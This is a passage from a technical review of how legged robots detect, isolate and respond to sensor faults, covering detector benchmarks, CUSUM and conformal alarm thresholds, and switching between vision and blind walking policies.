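The size of the benefit depends heavily on the choice of faults. Ziegler and colleagues chose ten faults during development because of how their method performed on them. On the nine of these that they repaired, the number of episodes in which the robot walked rose from 92 to 219 of 288, a gain of 44 percentage points. On the other eleven faults, it rose from 167 to 210 of 352, a gain of 12 points. The smaller gain is a better guide to how the method would handle new faults.

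During an episode, the detector must also determine whether there is a fault. It raised an alarm in 454 of the 640 faulty episodes and in none of the 64 fault-free ones, though 64 episodes are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent. Of the 454 alarms, 444 came at 5.48 seconds, the earliest moment the rule allowed. The faults were present from the start, so the result doesn't show how quickly the detector would react to a fault that begins later. The tests also supplied the correct alarm threshold for noisy or noise-free sensors, which a real robot would have to determine itself.

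### Why accurate imitation was not enough

Boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Ziegler and colleagues trained them on the same data as the surrogate and used a standard method, TreeSHAP, to divide each prediction among the inputs. The trees and the surrogate each explained almost 98% of the variation in the policy's actions on fault-free runs, but the trees identified only 5 of the 37 faults, and their repairs did not clearly improve walking.

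One possible reason is that a decision tree's output stops changing once a reading passes the tree's last threshold. A very large bias then has no more effect than a moderate one, whereas a sensor's contribution in the surrogate keeps growing with its reading. Another is that healthy data do not determine how much each sensor should contribute to a model's predictions when the sensors normally agree. Ziegler and colleagues did not test these explanations, and they caution that the two methods flagged different moments as abnormal. The result still shows that accurate imitation of healthy behaviour is weak evidence that a model can diagnose faults.

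The gradient method and the surrogate are more closely matched. The gradient method calculates how strongly the policy's commands respond to each unusual reading, so it needs access to the policy's internals. On the Go2, it identified more faults than the surrogate, though the difference could be due to chance. Its repairs led to slightly fewer successful walks. It did better than the surrogate on two other simulated robots, the Go1 and the larger ANYmal C.

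| Robot | No repair | Boosted trees | Surrogate | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go1, walked of 352 | 197 | 266 | 305 | 319 |
| ANYmal C, walked of 352 | 162 | 239 | 265 | 283 |

The surrogate identified 6 of 13 faults on the Go1 and 8 of 13 on the ANYmal C, so an engineer with access to the policy has good reason to try gradients first.

The surrogate also relies on the front left foot's contact sensor to estimate the phase. When Ziegler and colleagues injected faults into that sensor, 71 of 96 walks succeeded with repair, compared with 76 without it. They also note that all the evidence comes from one policy in simulation, that each robot needed its own surrogate, and that they have not tested simultaneous faults or measured the delay on a robot's computer.

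### Ensembles and single models on the same faults

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that ensembles did best among three methods based on uncertainty. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared fifteen detectors, including some not based on uncertainty, on six simulated tasks, three of which involve running or walking. The faults were noise, readings that dropped to zero, a sudden shift of all readings, and a stuck actuator.

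| Detector | AUROC | Average delay | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement of an ensemble | 0.864 | 27 steps | 2.9 µs |
| PEDM, prediction error of an ensemble | 0.917 | 13 steps | 222 µs |
| Prediction error of one network | 0.911 | 12 steps | 0.6 µs |
| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 31 steps | 0.6 µs |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 46 steps | 18,400 µs |
| ACTI, the new method | 0.958 | 11 steps | 1.7 µs |

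A single network's prediction error was a better detector than an ensemble's disagreement, probably because disagreement is calculated without the observation that follows. PEDM uses that observation, but it was only slightly more accurate than the single network and took about 350 times as long. DEXTER would take nearly all of a 20-millisecond control step.

ACTI compares how well one network predicts the next state with how well another reconstructs the previous one. It then averages the resulting score over 20 steps and corrects for changes that are normal at that point in an episode. A version with only the forward-prediction network had a similar AUROC and raised the alarm about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version. At medium severity, averaging over 20 steps rather than scoring single steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but added four steps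 of delay. Averaging might also help an ensemble, so ACTI's lead does not isolate the effect of using one network instead of several.

The detector in *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only two simple statistics, the average over an episode and a measure of similarity to the training data. It matched or outperformed more complex detectors with about 600 times less computation.

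Delayed readings remain a weak point. ACTI's AUROC for them was only about 0.68 on two of the tasks, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) had already found them hard to detect. A reading from a few steps earlier still looks normal. The comparison of fifteen detectors added the three main sensor faults to recordings after the run, so the simulated robots did not react to them.

The table compares what these methods require and how far researchers have tested them.

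| Method | Access needed | Runtime cost | Can it isolate a sensor? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with shared sensors | Data to train several networks | One run per member | Only with extra tests, such as masking | Simulated arms with corrupted observations |
| Ensemble with different sensors | Several independent sources of the same quantity | One run per member | Yes, with at least three sources | Real model car, which chose between networks but did not diagnose sensors |
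| Prediction from other sensors | Healthy recordings | One run, more to isolate several faults | Yes, but errors can spread to healthy sensors | Plant recordings with added offsets |
| Autoencoder | Healthy recordings | One small network per sensor or group | Yes, with separate errors | Real four-legged robot with missing legs |
| Physical model | Accurate equations | Usually low | Yes, with enough different equations | Long use in engineering, but weak when contacts are uncertain |
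| Action monitor | Planned actions and successful runs | One plan for *ActProbe*, many for Sentinel | No | Simulated and real manipulation without sensor faults |
| Surrogate | The policy's inputs and outputs | One simple model, not yet timed on a robot | Yes, one fault at a time | Three simulated four-legged robots |

None of these works compares how well an ensemble and the other methods isolate the same sensor faults. Mittag and colleagues give each detector one overall score, which does not identify a sensor, and Ziegler and colleagues did not include an ensemble. Running an ensemble on the 37 faults from Ziegler and colleagues would show whether it can identify more than the 27 that the surrogate identified.

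## Setting the alarm

Disagreement and residuals fluctuate even when every sensor works, so a detector needs a rule for when a value is high enough to raise an alarm. Most rules begin by converting each value to a common scale:

z = (value − healthy average) / healthy standard deviation

A z of 2 then means two standard deviations above normal, whether the signal is a gyroscope residual or the disagreement of five networks.

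### False alarms from a simple limit

Suppose a robot checks 30 independent signals against an alarm limit at 50 Hz, for a total of 1,500 checks per second. If the healthy values are Gaussian, 4.55% of them lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. A two-standard-deviation limit would therefore produce about 68 false alarms per second on a robot with no faults.

Raising the limit to three standard deviations reduces false alarms to four per second, and raising it to five reduces them to about three per hour. But a high limit misses small faults. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers the same problem for 100,000 signals checked once per second. Limiting false alarms to one every ten days requires a limit of about 6.8 standard deviations, which can hide slowly developing faults.

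Other rules use the fact that a fault usually lasts longer than a random fluctuation. The detector can wait until the limit is crossed several times in a row, compare a moving average with the limit, or add up small deviations over time.

### The cumulative sum

The statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954. At every step the detector updates one number:

S = max(0, S + z − k)

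It raises an alarm when S reaches h. When the sensor is healthy, z averages zero, so subtracting k pulls S back down. The lower limit of zero keeps S from becoming negative during a long healthy period, which would delay the alarm for a new fault.

In this invented example, a sensor has a bias of about one standard deviation, with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
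|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 | −0.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| S | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The alarm comes at step 10, although no single value is above 2.1.

Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best k is half the bias the detector should find, so a k of 0.5 suits a bias of one standard deviation. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) credits Moustakides with proving in 1986 that the CUSUM is optimal for a bias of this size, meaning that no other rule has a shorter worst-case delay for the same average time between false alarms.

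The choice of h sets the balance between delay and false alarms. The first three rows below come from a table by the software company SAS. The other two use Siegmund's approximation, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) also uses. The times assume a rate of 50 Hz.

| h | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay for a bias of one standard deviation |
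|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 steps (6.7 s) | 8.4 steps (0.17 s) |
| 5 | 931 steps (19 s) | 10.4 steps (0.21 s) |
| 6 | 2,553 steps (51 s) | 12.4 steps (0.25 s) |
| 10 | about 141,000 steps (47 min) | about 20 steps (0.41 s) |
| 15 | about 21 million steps (117 h) | about 30 steps (0.61 s) |

For k = 0.5, the average time between false alarms on a healthy signal is approximately 2(e^b − b − 1) steps, where b = h + 1.166. This gives 938 steps for h = 5, close to the 931 in the table. Because of the exponential term, raising h by one multiplies this time by about 2.7, but it adds only two steps of delay.

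These figures apply to a single sum that detects only upward shifts. Detecting shifts in both directions on 30 signals takes 60 sums, which at h = 5 would together raise about three false alarms per second. Reducing the total to one per hour requires an h of about 14.3.

The next table compares the rules when each is set to about one false alarm per hour for the whole robot.

| Rule | Setting | Delay, bias of 1 standard deviation | Delay, bias of 4 standard deviations |
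|---|---|---|---|
| Single limit | 5.2 | 26 min | 0.18 s |
| Five crossings in a row | 2 | 4 min | 0.11 s |
| Moving average of 25 values | about 1.0 | about 0.6 s | about 0.14 s |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5 | h = 14.3 | 0.6 s | 0.09 s |

The CUSUM and the moving average are far better than the other rules at finding a small bias. The moving average does nearly as well as the CUSUM here because its window happens to suit this bias. A single limit is useful for catching a large spike that lasts one step, which would not trigger the five-crossings rule. Combining a high limit with a CUSUM therefore makes sense, provided the false alarms from both are counted.

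Even 0.6 seconds may be too long if the fault affects balance. An error in lean that doubles every 0.2 seconds would grow eightfold in that time. An engineer should therefore find out how long the robot can tolerate each fault before choosing h.

### Why real false-alarm rates differ

The calculations above assume that each residual is independent of the last. On a walking robot, an unusual residual often stays unusual for several steps, because the body and legs move smoothly. Suppose each healthy residual is 0.9 times the previous one plus a new random term. After one residual falls outside two standard deviations, the next has a nearly 60% chance of doing so too, compared with 4.55% if they were independent. Five such residuals in a row then become common on a healthy robot.

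The CUSUM has the same problem, since errors in the same direction add up. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) gives the factor by which correlation increases the variance of a CUSUM statistic:

1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

Here ρ₁ is the correlation between successive values, ρ₂ the correlation between values two steps apart, and so on. In the example, the factor is 19, so the standard deviation is about 4.4 times as large as it would be if the values were independent.

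*A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) describes two remedies, raising the threshold or using a variance estimate that includes the correlation. In one of its simulated tests, with a weak correlation of 0.25, the two remedies gave similar false-alarm rates and delays. Strong correlation is harder to correct for, because raising the threshold to restore the intended false-alarm rate is likely to make the test miss more real changes.

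Pre-whitening is another common remedy. The detector predicts each value from the previous ones and monitors only the prediction error. This removes most of the correlation but, like any prediction from a sensor's own previous readings, can hide a constant bias. In the example, a bias of one standard deviation shrinks to 0.23 standard deviations after the first step.

An ensemble's variance cannot fall below zero but occasionally rises far above its average, so its distribution is skewed rather than Gaussian. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) found that on skewed data, an ordinary CUSUM's false-alarm rate could be very different from the intended one. Setting the limits by resampling healthy data kept the average time between false alarms close to its target of 200 steps.

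Small errors in estimating the healthy standard deviation can also change the false alarm rate a lot. If the true value is 10% higher than the estimate, a limit of 5.2 standard deviations gives about twelve false alarms per hour instead of one. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites a realistic example in which using an estimated variance made the true time between false alarms differ from the intended time by a factor of about a hundred.

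### Calibrating on fault-free runs

Because of these problems, it is safer to set the final threshold from complete fault-free runs than from a formula. The engineer runs the detector on each and records its highest score, which for a CUSUM is the highest value of S.

The simplest threshold is the highest score in any healthy calibration run, and Cao and colleagues set their isolation threshold in a similar way. With 100 calibration runs, a new healthy run under the same conditions has about a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, because each of the 101 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. However, one unusual calibration run can raise the threshold so much that the detector misses real faults.

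A quantile ignores the most extreme runs. Conformal prediction chooses the quantile so that a new healthy run has at most a chosen probability α of a false alarm:

1. Sort the highest scores of the n calibration runs from low to high.
2. Calculate (n + 1) × (1 − α) and round up.
3. Use the score at that position as the threshold.

With 99 runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. With 19 runs, it is the highest score. With fewer than 19, a 5% guarantee is impossible because the required position is past the end of the list. Agia calibrated his monitor with 50 runs for each simulated task but only 10 for the real robot. With 10 runs, the lowest false-alarm probability that can be guaranteed is about 9% per run.

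A low probability of a false alarm per run can still mean frequent false alarms. If each run lasts 20 seconds, a 5% probability per run means an average of nine false alarms per hour. Guaranteeing an average of at most one per hour takes at least 179 calibration runs, or almost an hour of healthy walking. In general, the healthy data must last about as long as the desired average time between false alarms.

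Splitting one long recording into single time steps does not solve this problem, because neighbouring steps are correlated. When Kulkarni and colleagues calibrated their velocity bounds, they kept only every 20th error from one robot and every 35th from another. For the first robot, recorded at 100 Hz, this left five values per second.

The conformal guarantee holds even when values within a run are non-Gaussian or correlated, but new runs must come from the same conditions as the calibration runs, which is no longer true when the terrain changes. If grass increases the spread of the residuals by 50%, a limit calibrated at 5.2 standard deviations on concrete is only about 3.5 standard deviations on grass, and false alarms rise from one to about 2,800 per hour.

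Real data can differ from the calibration data in less obvious ways. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) uses a CUSUM to monitor a space launcher's engine. The false-alarm rate rose from 3% on one test set to 6% on another, and raising the thresholds to correct this led to more missed faults.

### Pushes, ice and tall grass

The hardest false alarms to avoid come from real events, such as a push, that make the readings unusual. A threshold high enough that no push triggers an alarm would also miss many faults, so the detector needs to use the pattern of the readings as well as their size.

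| Event | What becomes unusual | What helps identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Push | Accelerometer and gyroscope, then the joints as the robot recovers | The changes fit a single movement of the body and then fade |
| Ice | Body speed calculated from the slipping leg | The error ends when the foot lifts, and can affect any leg that steps on the ice |
| Tall grass | Ground height from the depth camera | The proprioceptive sensors still agree with each other |
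| Gyroscope bias | Gyroscope, then the robot's movement as the policy reacts | The other sensors show no matching rotation |
| Encoder offset | One joint angle and the speed calculated from that leg | The error stays with the same leg on every surface |

Comparing the gyroscope with the direction of gravity can distinguish a push from a bias in the pitch rate. A push that turns the body forwards at 0.3 rad/s for 0.2 seconds tilts it by about 3.4 degrees, and the direction of gravity changes to match. A bias of 0.3 rad/s causes no matching change, so the disagreement grows with time.

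This check needs a measurement of gravity that does not depend on the gyroscope. The orientation filter inside the inertial unit uses the gyroscope, so its estimate may at first follow the bias. The accelerometer can supply the measurement, but only when the body is not accelerating much, so the detector may have to wait until the push is over. The check is easier if the robot can safely stand still, because a healthy gyroscope should then read close to zero on any surface.

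Waiting before raising an alarm also helps because most pushes are short. One option is to cap z at 3, so that no single step can add more than 2.5 to the CUSUM. With h = 14.3, the CUSUM then takes at least six steps to reach the threshold from zero, so a five-step disturbance cannot trigger an alarm by itself, though a longer push still can. Switching the alarm off for a second after every push would prevent these false alarms, but a push can also loosen a connector, so the detector would be off when a fault is more likely.

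In tall grass, a working depth camera measures the top of the grass instead of the ground. The policy should then rely less on the camera's terrain readings, just as it should if the camera were broken, but a maintenance system should not report the camera as faulty.

To set thresholds that work during disturbances, the engineer needs fault-free calibration runs with pushes, slippery ground and vegetation. A single threshold set on a mix of these and ordinary runs can still give many false alarms in one condition. If 90 of 100 runs are on flat ground and 10 include pushes, a threshold that five runs exceed has an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, but all five could be push runs, which would make the rate for pushes 50%. Setting a separate threshold for each condition, with a 5% guarantee for each, requires at least 19 runs per condition. The robot must also recognise which condition it is in,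 or else use the highest of the thresholds everywhere.

The engineer also needs runs that combine a fault with a disturbance, to check that a rule for ignoring pushes does not cause the detector to miss the fault. Runs with disturbances but no faults can reveal detectors that raise alarms at anything unfamiliar. In Agia's box-closing tests, detectors that compared observations with familiar ones raised false alarms when the policy succeeded with boxes of unfamiliar sizes.

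### What to report

A detector's performance takes at least four figures to describe.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Time from the start of the fault to the alarm | It leaves out faults that the detector never finds |
| Missed faults | Share of injected faults with no alarm | An alarm before the fault starts can count as a success |
| False alarms per hour | Separate alarms during healthy operation, divided by the hours | The rate may apply only to easy terrain |
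| Correct isolation | Share of faults for which the detector names the right sensor | The share is higher if it leaves out missed faults |

Average delay should be reported with the number of missed faults, because a detector that finds only large faults can have a very short average delay. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for monitoring medical risk models, reports both for a CUSUM at several thresholds. Moving from the lowest threshold to the highest reduced false alarms from 59 to 11, but it also reduced detections from 41 to 38 of 48 changes and increased the average delay from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring periods. The same measurements for a robot would let an engineer choose a threshold by weighing the harm of a missed fault against that of an unnecessary stop.

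The isolation rate can be measured as a share of detected faults or of all faults. If a detector finds 80 of 100 faults and identifies the right sensor for 60 of those 80, the rate is 75% of detected faults or 60% of all faults. The test should also record which healthy sensors the detector wrongly flags, since losing some of them could make the robot fall.

Many of the studies use AUROC, but it does not replace these figures. A score can separate healthy and faulty steps well and still give too many alarms, because healthy steps are much more common. If 1% of healthy steps exceed the threshold, a 50 Hz detector flags 1,800 steps per hour of healthy operation. Successive flagged steps should count as one alarm, so the test needs a rule for when an alarm ends.

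The average time between false alarms is also a poor guide to whether a particular mission will have one. If false alarms occur independently and average one per hour, a 20-minute mission has a 28% chance of at least one. *Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013) therefore limits the probability of a false alarm within any given period instead of the average time between alarms. For a robot, the length of a mission is a natural period.

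When two detectors run on the same recordings, the paired test used for policies can also show whether one misses significantly fewer faults.

### When a test has no false alarms

Observing no false alarms does not show that the rate is zero. Ziegler and colleagues' detector, for example, raised none in 64 fault-free episodes. The Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown proportion, has a simple upper limit when there are no events in n runs:

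upper limit = z² / (n + z²)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96, so the limit is 3.84 / 67.84, or 5.7%. The result is therefore compatible with a false alarm in about one of every 18 episodes.

If each episode lasted the full 20 seconds, the robot walked for about 21 minutes without a false alarm. If false alarms are independent and none have occurred, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about three divided by the observation time, or 8.4 per hour here. Showing that the rate is below one per hour would take about three hours without a false alarm, and showing that it is below one per 100 hours would take about 300 hours.

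The same calculation applies to missed faults. A detector that catches all 20 injected faults could still miss up to 16% of similar ones.

### Diagnostic coverage

Machine-safety standards such as ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of control systems, use a measure called diagnostic coverage. It is the share of dangerous failures that the machine's own checks detect, weighted by how often each failure occurs:

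diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

This invented example shows why the weighting matters.

| Fault | Dangerous failures per million hours | Share detected | Detected failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope bias | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Stuck encoder | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Frozen camera | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Total | 100 | | 69 |

The diagnostic coverage is 69%, lower than the 80% plain average of the three detection rates, because the camera fails most often and has the least reliable detector. Converting detection rates from fault injection into diagnostic coverage requires failure rates for each sensor, which field studies of legged robots do not provide. An engineer can still calculate coverage for several plausible sets of failure rates and report the range.

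Which failures are dangerous depends on the policy. Losing a shin encoder would be dangerous with an ordinary Cassie policy, because the robot fell without it, but probably not with the policy trained with masking. Better training can therefore make the robot safer yet lower the measured coverage, if the easily detected failures become harmless and only those that are hard to detect remain dangerous.

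Coverage also doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that raises an alarm at every step would score 100%. For a walking robot, it makes sense to count a failure as detected only if the alarm comes early enough to prevent the fall.

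## What the robot should do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the robot can do something safer than carry on. The robot can mask the suspect sensor, gradually lower its weight, repair its reading, switch to a policy or estimator that does not use it, or slow down and stop.

| Response | What it requires | Where it fits best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the sensor | A policy trained with masking, and a diagnosis of which sensor is faulty | Other sensors carry similar information | The robot masks a healthy sensor |
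| Repair the reading | A good estimate of the error, or a good substitute | Steady biases; noisy or partly covered images | The repair removes useful information |
| Switch policy or estimator | A fallback that works on the terrain ahead | Camera faults on ground that the robot can cross blind | Switching too late or too often |
| Lower the weight | A policy or filter that can use doubtful readings | Faults that grow slowly or leave some information intact | The bad reading keeps some influence |
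| Slow down and stop | A controller that can reach a safe standstill | Unknown faults, or too few healthy sensors | The robot falls while stopping |

Masking and repair have to apply to every part of the software that uses the reading, including the PD loop, which Ziegler and colleagues' phase-based repair did not correct.

### When switching pays

Suppose a vision policy succeeds 95% of the time with a healthy camera and 20% of the time with a faulty one. A blind policy succeeds 70% of the time either way. If the probability of a camera fault is p, the vision policy's chance of success is

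0.95 × (1 − p) + 0.20 × p = 0.95 − 0.75p

This equals 0.70 when p is one third, so the robot should switch to the blind policy once the probability of a fault exceeds one third. In general, the limit is

(vision success when healthy − blind success) / (vision success when healthy − vision success when faulty)

An alarm does not always raise the probability of a fault above this limit. Suppose the camera is faulty 1% of the time, and the alarm is on 90% of the time when the camera is faulty and 5% of the time when it is healthy. When the alarm is on, the probability of a fault is only 15%, so the robot should keep using the vision policy. If the alarm is on just 1% of the time when the camera is healthy, the probability rises to 48% and the robot should switch policies.

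The limit also depends on the terrain. The next table keeps the vision policy's success rates the same and changes only the blind policy's.

| Terrain | Blind policy's success | Switch when the probability of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 93% | 3% |
| Rough ground | 70% | 33% |
| High steps | 40% | 73% |
| Wide gaps | 5% | Never |

At a wide gap, the blind policy is worse than the vision policy even when the camera is certainly faulty. Both are bad choices in that case, so the robot needs the option of stopping. If the engineer counts a safe stop as half a success and a fall as zero, stopping in front of the gap is better than using the vision policy once the probability of a fault exceeds 60%.

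A robot that uses the same limit on all terrain will switch too late on flat ground and too early at obstacles. If its camera has failed, the robot may not know which terrain is ahead, but it can use a map or the last good images.

### Switching on the evidence of the images

*RENet* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) includes a switch of this kind for the four-legged Go1. RENet has two learned estimators and one walking policy. One estimator reads the last two depth images and ten steps of proprioception, and the other reads only the proprioception. Both estimate the body's velocity and produce a short list of numbers for the policy. The vision estimator also learns to predict the height of the feet above the ground and a map of the terrain.

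The policy and both estimators train together. On terrain that the robot can cross without vision, such as stairs and uneven ground, training alternates between the estimators every 20 iterations. On gaps and high platforms, it always uses the vision estimator. The policy has a separate input for each estimator, and the unused input is all zeros. The policy therefore learns to walk with either estimator, and when the real robot switches between them, the policy receives a kind of input it has seen in training.

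An autoencoder, trained on pairs of depth images from the simulator, decides which estimator to use. Zhang and colleagues set the limit for the reconstruction error at the highest value from their tests in the simulator. A smoothing filter then updates a trust value P after each check:

new P = (1 − γ) × old P + γ × result

The result is 1 if the reconstruction error is below the limit and 0 if it is above. The robot uses the vision estimator while P is above 0.5. With γ = 0.1, a single bad image barely lowers P, so the robot doesn't switch back and forth.

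In simulation, 20 robots walked on flat ground at a commanded 0.6 m/s, and after three seconds their depth images became noisy. With the vision estimator alone, the robots wobbled at 30% Gaussian noise or 10% salt-and-pepper noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. Some fell at the highest levels, 100% Gaussian and 70% salt-and-pepper. With RENet, they walked steadily in all six noise conditions. Flat ground is the easiest case for switching, because the fallback needs no vision there. The comparison also did not include a vision estimator trained with heavy noise, which might not have needed a fallback.

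On the real robot, RENet switched to proprioception when the camera was covered and when the robot was in dense grass. It also switched by mistake when the robot came close to the edge of a high stair. The images looked abnormal there because the real camera, unlike the simulated one, cannot measure distances below about 10 centimetres. The robot did not fall, since it can climb stairs without vision, but the same mistake in front of a gap could be much more serious.

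The longest test was an outdoor run of about one kilometre in 25 minutes, over dense grass, stairs, a steep slope, gaps and a 48-centimetre platform. Nobody had to intervene. However, by the calculation used for false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as seven interventions per hour, and there was no run without the switch for comparison. Zhang and colleagues say that strong outdoor light remains a weakness.

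### How fast RENet can switch

Zhang and colleagues report that the filter keeps the switching delay below 0.04 seconds with γ = 0.1. This is hard to reconcile with the filter's equation. If P starts at 1 and every check then fails, it falls as follows:

| Failed checks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The switch requires seven failed checks. According to the paper, the image modules run at 10 Hz, so seven checks take about 0.7 seconds. A robot moving at 0.6 m/s covers about 40 centimetres in that time. Even at the policy's rate of 50 Hz, seven checks would take 0.14 seconds. Fitting them into 0.04 seconds would require about 175 checks per second.

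The delay could be shorter if earlier bad images had already brought P close to 0.5, or if the measurement started some time after the images went bad. The paper does not define the delay precisely enough to tell. Anyone who copies the design should plan for the longer figure and measure the delay from the first bad image. Raising γ to 0.3 would reduce the number of failed checks needed for a switch to two, but two bad images in a row would then be enough to cause a false switch.

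### Switching on predicted returns

In *VB-Com*, Ren, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a different trigger on two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and H1. They trained a vision policy, which reads a height map built from lidar, and a separate blind policy. For each policy, another network predicts the return, meaning the reward the robot can expect over the next stretch of walking. The robot normally uses the policy with the higher predicted return. It also switches to the blind policy when the predicted return suddenly falls.

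Both return estimators use only proprioception, so a bad height map cannot corrupt them directly, but they also respond only after the error has disturbed the robot's movement, for instance when a foot hits a hurdle missing from the map. RENet's autoencoder can respond before any contact, but it would probably miss a frozen image that still looks normal. VB-Com could detect that failure from the collision that follows.

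In simulation, Ren and colleagues added noise to the height map on courses with gaps, hurdles and obstacles. The table gives the share of goals the robot reached and the share of time steps with a forbidden contact.

| Method | Goals, no noise | Goals, full noise | Contacts, no noise | Contacts, full noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision policy | 73.6% | 48.7% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Blind policy | 83.8% | 83.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
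| VB-Com | 84.1% | 84.8% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

The blind policy reached more goals than the vision policy even with a perfect map, so if only goals counted, the robot should always have used the blind policy. Ren and colleagues suggest the map was too short for the widest gaps, since it extended only 5 centimetres beyond their width. VB-Com reached about as many goals as the blind policy, with fewer collisions when the map was good. A vision policy trained with the same noise as in the test reached 80.5% of the goals at full noise, with contacts in 3.5% of steps, so ordinary noise training came fairly close to VB-Com.

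Without the sudden-fall trigger, VB-Com reached only 48.5% of the goals, almost the same as the vision policy alone at full noise. Ren and colleagues found that prediction errors often kept the blind policy's predicted return from exceeding the vision policy's, even when the robot was in trouble. Comparing the two returns therefore seems to have contributed little by itself.

On the real robots, VB-Com recovered after colliding with two hurdles absent from its height map, and took a longer step after missing a gap. The longer step works only if it can reach ground, which Ren and colleagues name as a limit of the method.

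### Blending instead of switching

A switch discards all of the camera's information, even when half of the image is still good. *CAP* (2026) describes a policy for the G1 that always uses both vision and proprioception. A recurrent network learns to reconstruct clean depth images from corrupted ones, a second network summarises recent proprioception, and the policy receives both outputs. Training also sometimes removes the vision network's output, adds noise to it or swaps it with that of another simulated robot, so the policy learns not to depend on it completely.

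In the first comparison with hard switching, *CAP* succeeded in 97.9% of simulated trials on heavily corrupted images, while a switching policy modelled on RENet succeeded in 20.1%. The switching policy managed 80.6% on stairs but failed every trial on platforms, gaps and hurdles, as the calculation above predicts for terrain that requires vision. It had also trained with only mild image noise, so the comparison was unfair.

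In a second test, the switching policy had the same training noise and network capacity. The figures are success rates in simulation.

| Method | Nearly clean images | Mild corruption | Heavy corruption | Camera covered, stairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched switching policy | 98.0% | 91.9% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| *CAP* | 99.4% | 98.7% | 97.6% | 93.8% |

Training with noise removed most of the switching policy's disadvantage. But this is weak evidence about switching itself, because the matched policy almost never switched. The researchers tried ten switching limits and kept the highest, which gave the best results in a validation test. With this limit, the policy used its proprioception-only branch less than 1% of the time in every condition. The validation test did not include a fully covered camera, a condition in which switching earlier might have helped on the stairs. The comparison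 mainly shows that switching away from bad images is less useful when the policy has been trained on them.

On the real G1, CAP completed all 20 trials with a clear view and 19 of 20 with the camera partly covered. With the camera fully covered, it climbed the stairs in all five trials but failed all five on each of the platform, gap and mixed-terrain courses. These failures are consistent with the view that proprioception alone is not enough at such obstacles, although five failures in five trials are also compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%. In one longer run, the robot climbed stairs with the camera covered and then crossed a gap after the view returned, without any explicit switch.

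Memory caused a smaller problem after the robot climbed stairs with the camera covered. It kept lifting its feet too high on the flat ground at the top because the vision network was still predicting stairs. The version trained with missing or altered vision outputs recovered after one unnecessary high step, and the version without this training recovered after two. This was a single illustrative case in simulation.

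Blending works only if the policy has trained with partly reliable input. In *PROOF*, the depth-camera controller for the Go2, the policy trained with terrain features that were either complete or exactly zero. Multiplying them by 0.5 would have produced input unlike its training data, so the researchers chose a hard gate, which either passes the features unchanged or sets them to zero.

The tests of *PROOF* also show that training the fallback made more difference than the gate. In simulation, on ordinary terrain with strongly corrupted images, a version whose teacher had never walked without terrain information failed every trial. When the teacher had practised this, success averaged 85% over five types of terrain without the gate and 99% with it. An engineer should therefore work on the fallback training before refining the gate.

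### Learning how far to trust each sensor

A sensor's weight can also fall gradually without an alarm. Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Stochastic Fault-Tolerant Control Using Precision Learning and Active Inference*, tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. In active inference, the controller estimates the arm's state and chooses its actions by minimising a single quantity, the free energy. Each sensor adds the following to it:

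½ × ω × ε² − ½ × log ω

Here ε is the difference between the sensor's reading and the one the controller predicts from its state estimate. The sensor's precision ω is the inverse of its variance and sets the sensor's weight. For a constant error, the sum is smallest when ω = 1/ε², so if a sensor's error grows tenfold, its weight should fall to a hundredth of its former value.

The controller adjusts the logarithm of the weight ω in small steps, which keeps ω positive. The logarithm changes at a rate proportional to 1 − ω × ε², where ε is the error. This expression averages about zero for a healthy sensor, falls to −99 when the error suddenly grows tenfold, and never exceeds 1. The weight can therefore drop much faster than it can recover, which is usually safer than the reverse.

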